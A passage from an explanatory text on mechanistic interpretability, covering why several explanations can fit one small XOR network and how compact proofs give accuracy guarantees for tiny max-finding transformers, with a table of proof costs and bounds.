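The programs look exact but still use softmax. The line `k == q` only raises the match score of identical tokens, so in a long input the other tokens can together outweigh a match. A reader who gives `==` its Python meaning will wrongly expect the program to ignore those other tokens. A program can also disagree with the network on up to a tenth of inputs, and an auditor still has to find out which ones.

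### Several explanations of one network

A program that agrees with a network on every input may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could check every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR by checking that A or B is true but not both, or by checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A".

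The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found many, and each could be validly interpreted as a series of logic gates in several ways. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Each algorithm passed this test perfectly in several places.

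Graded values cause part of this ambiguity. To read a unit as a logic gate, a researcher has to decide which of its values count as true. If a unit takes a different value on each of XOR's four possible inputs, there are 14 ways to count some but not all of the values as true, and each gives a different gate. If the unit takes only two values, it can only be one gate or its opposite. The requirement that all the gates fit together rules out some readings, but a graded unit starts with more of them than a two-valued one. The rest comes from duplication. If two parts of a network can do the same job, an explanation could name either, and this can happen in an exact program too.

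Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique, or whether any explanation is enough if it predicts what the network does and helps people control it. For XOR, all the successful explanations predict the same answers, because the tests covered all four inputs. In a large network, tests cover only a sample of inputs, and two explanations that agree on those inputs may disagree on others, as the simplified bracket models did. Someone who wants to change the network also needs to know which parts it uses, since removing one of two duplicates may have no effect.

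### Proving a limit on errors

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation only by whether it helps to prove something about the network's behavior, which avoids the choice between explanations. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, a single attention head and no feed-forward network, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

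The head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 raises its match score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. Given 40 and three copies of 39, the head puts a weight of about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 0.53, on 40, slightly more than it puts on the three copies of 39 together.

The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer, because each additional number multiplies the work by at least 64.

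A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 7, 12, 50, 23. The largest number is 50, and the last number, 23, supplies the query. The proof checks inputs that contain only 50, 23 and 7, and inputs that contain only 50, 23 and 12. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original, because averaging correct results can't produce a wrong one. The proof therefore needs to check only combinations of up to three different numbers. Graded matching helps the auditor here because softmax produces the average that the argument depends on. The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever one of its simpler versions fails, even if the model gets the original right.

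Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. If a number is at least 5 smaller than the largest, its weight is about 0.2% of the largest number's weight, so three such numbers together have about 0.6% of it. The proof can therefore assume the worst about what the head copies from all of them at once, instead of checking each one. In effect, this is an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most harmful values instead of their average ones.

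| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of up to three numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers and other details | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the adjustment below | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The adjustment shows how a proof can lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose one part of the network contributes −10 in case A and another contributes 10, while both contribute 0 in case B. The total is 0 in both cases. A proof that finds the worst value of each part separately adds −10 and 0 to get −10, although those two values never occur together. If the proof first moves the second part's average for each case into the first part, it gets the correct total of 0. Knowing which parts vary together doubled the guarantee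 in the table without making the proof noticeably longer.

Guarantees also tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. Some of the short proofs assume that match scores depend only on the size of the number, and models closer to this pattern had higher guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to judge explanations, since a good explanation should lead to a short proof and a tight guarantee.

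A guarantee of 95% accuracy would not satisfy an auditor who needs to know that a particular mistake never happens. But the proof based on three numbers also identifies the inputs it covers, so an auditor could use it to certify a class of inputs, such as those whose largest number exceeds the others by at least 10, if all their simpler versions pass.

Longer explanations are difficult mainly because small errors add up. The match scores in these models come from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product well by its main pattern. But when they approximated each matrix separately to shorten the proof, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

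For example, if 100 errors can each be 0.01 in either direction, the worst total is 1, but if their directions are random, the total is typically around 0.1. The proof has to use 1 unless someone can show that the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel, and the gap between the worst and typical totals could grow with each layer. In an exact program, a failed match contributes nothing, so there is no small error to carry forward. Sparse models might help similarly, because a parameter that is exactly zero adds no error, but neither Gross and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested such proofs on them.

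Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of what typically happens. This would avoid the worthless guarantees and could be good enough for predicting average performance, but it would give less protection against someone who searches for the rare inputs on which the errors line up.
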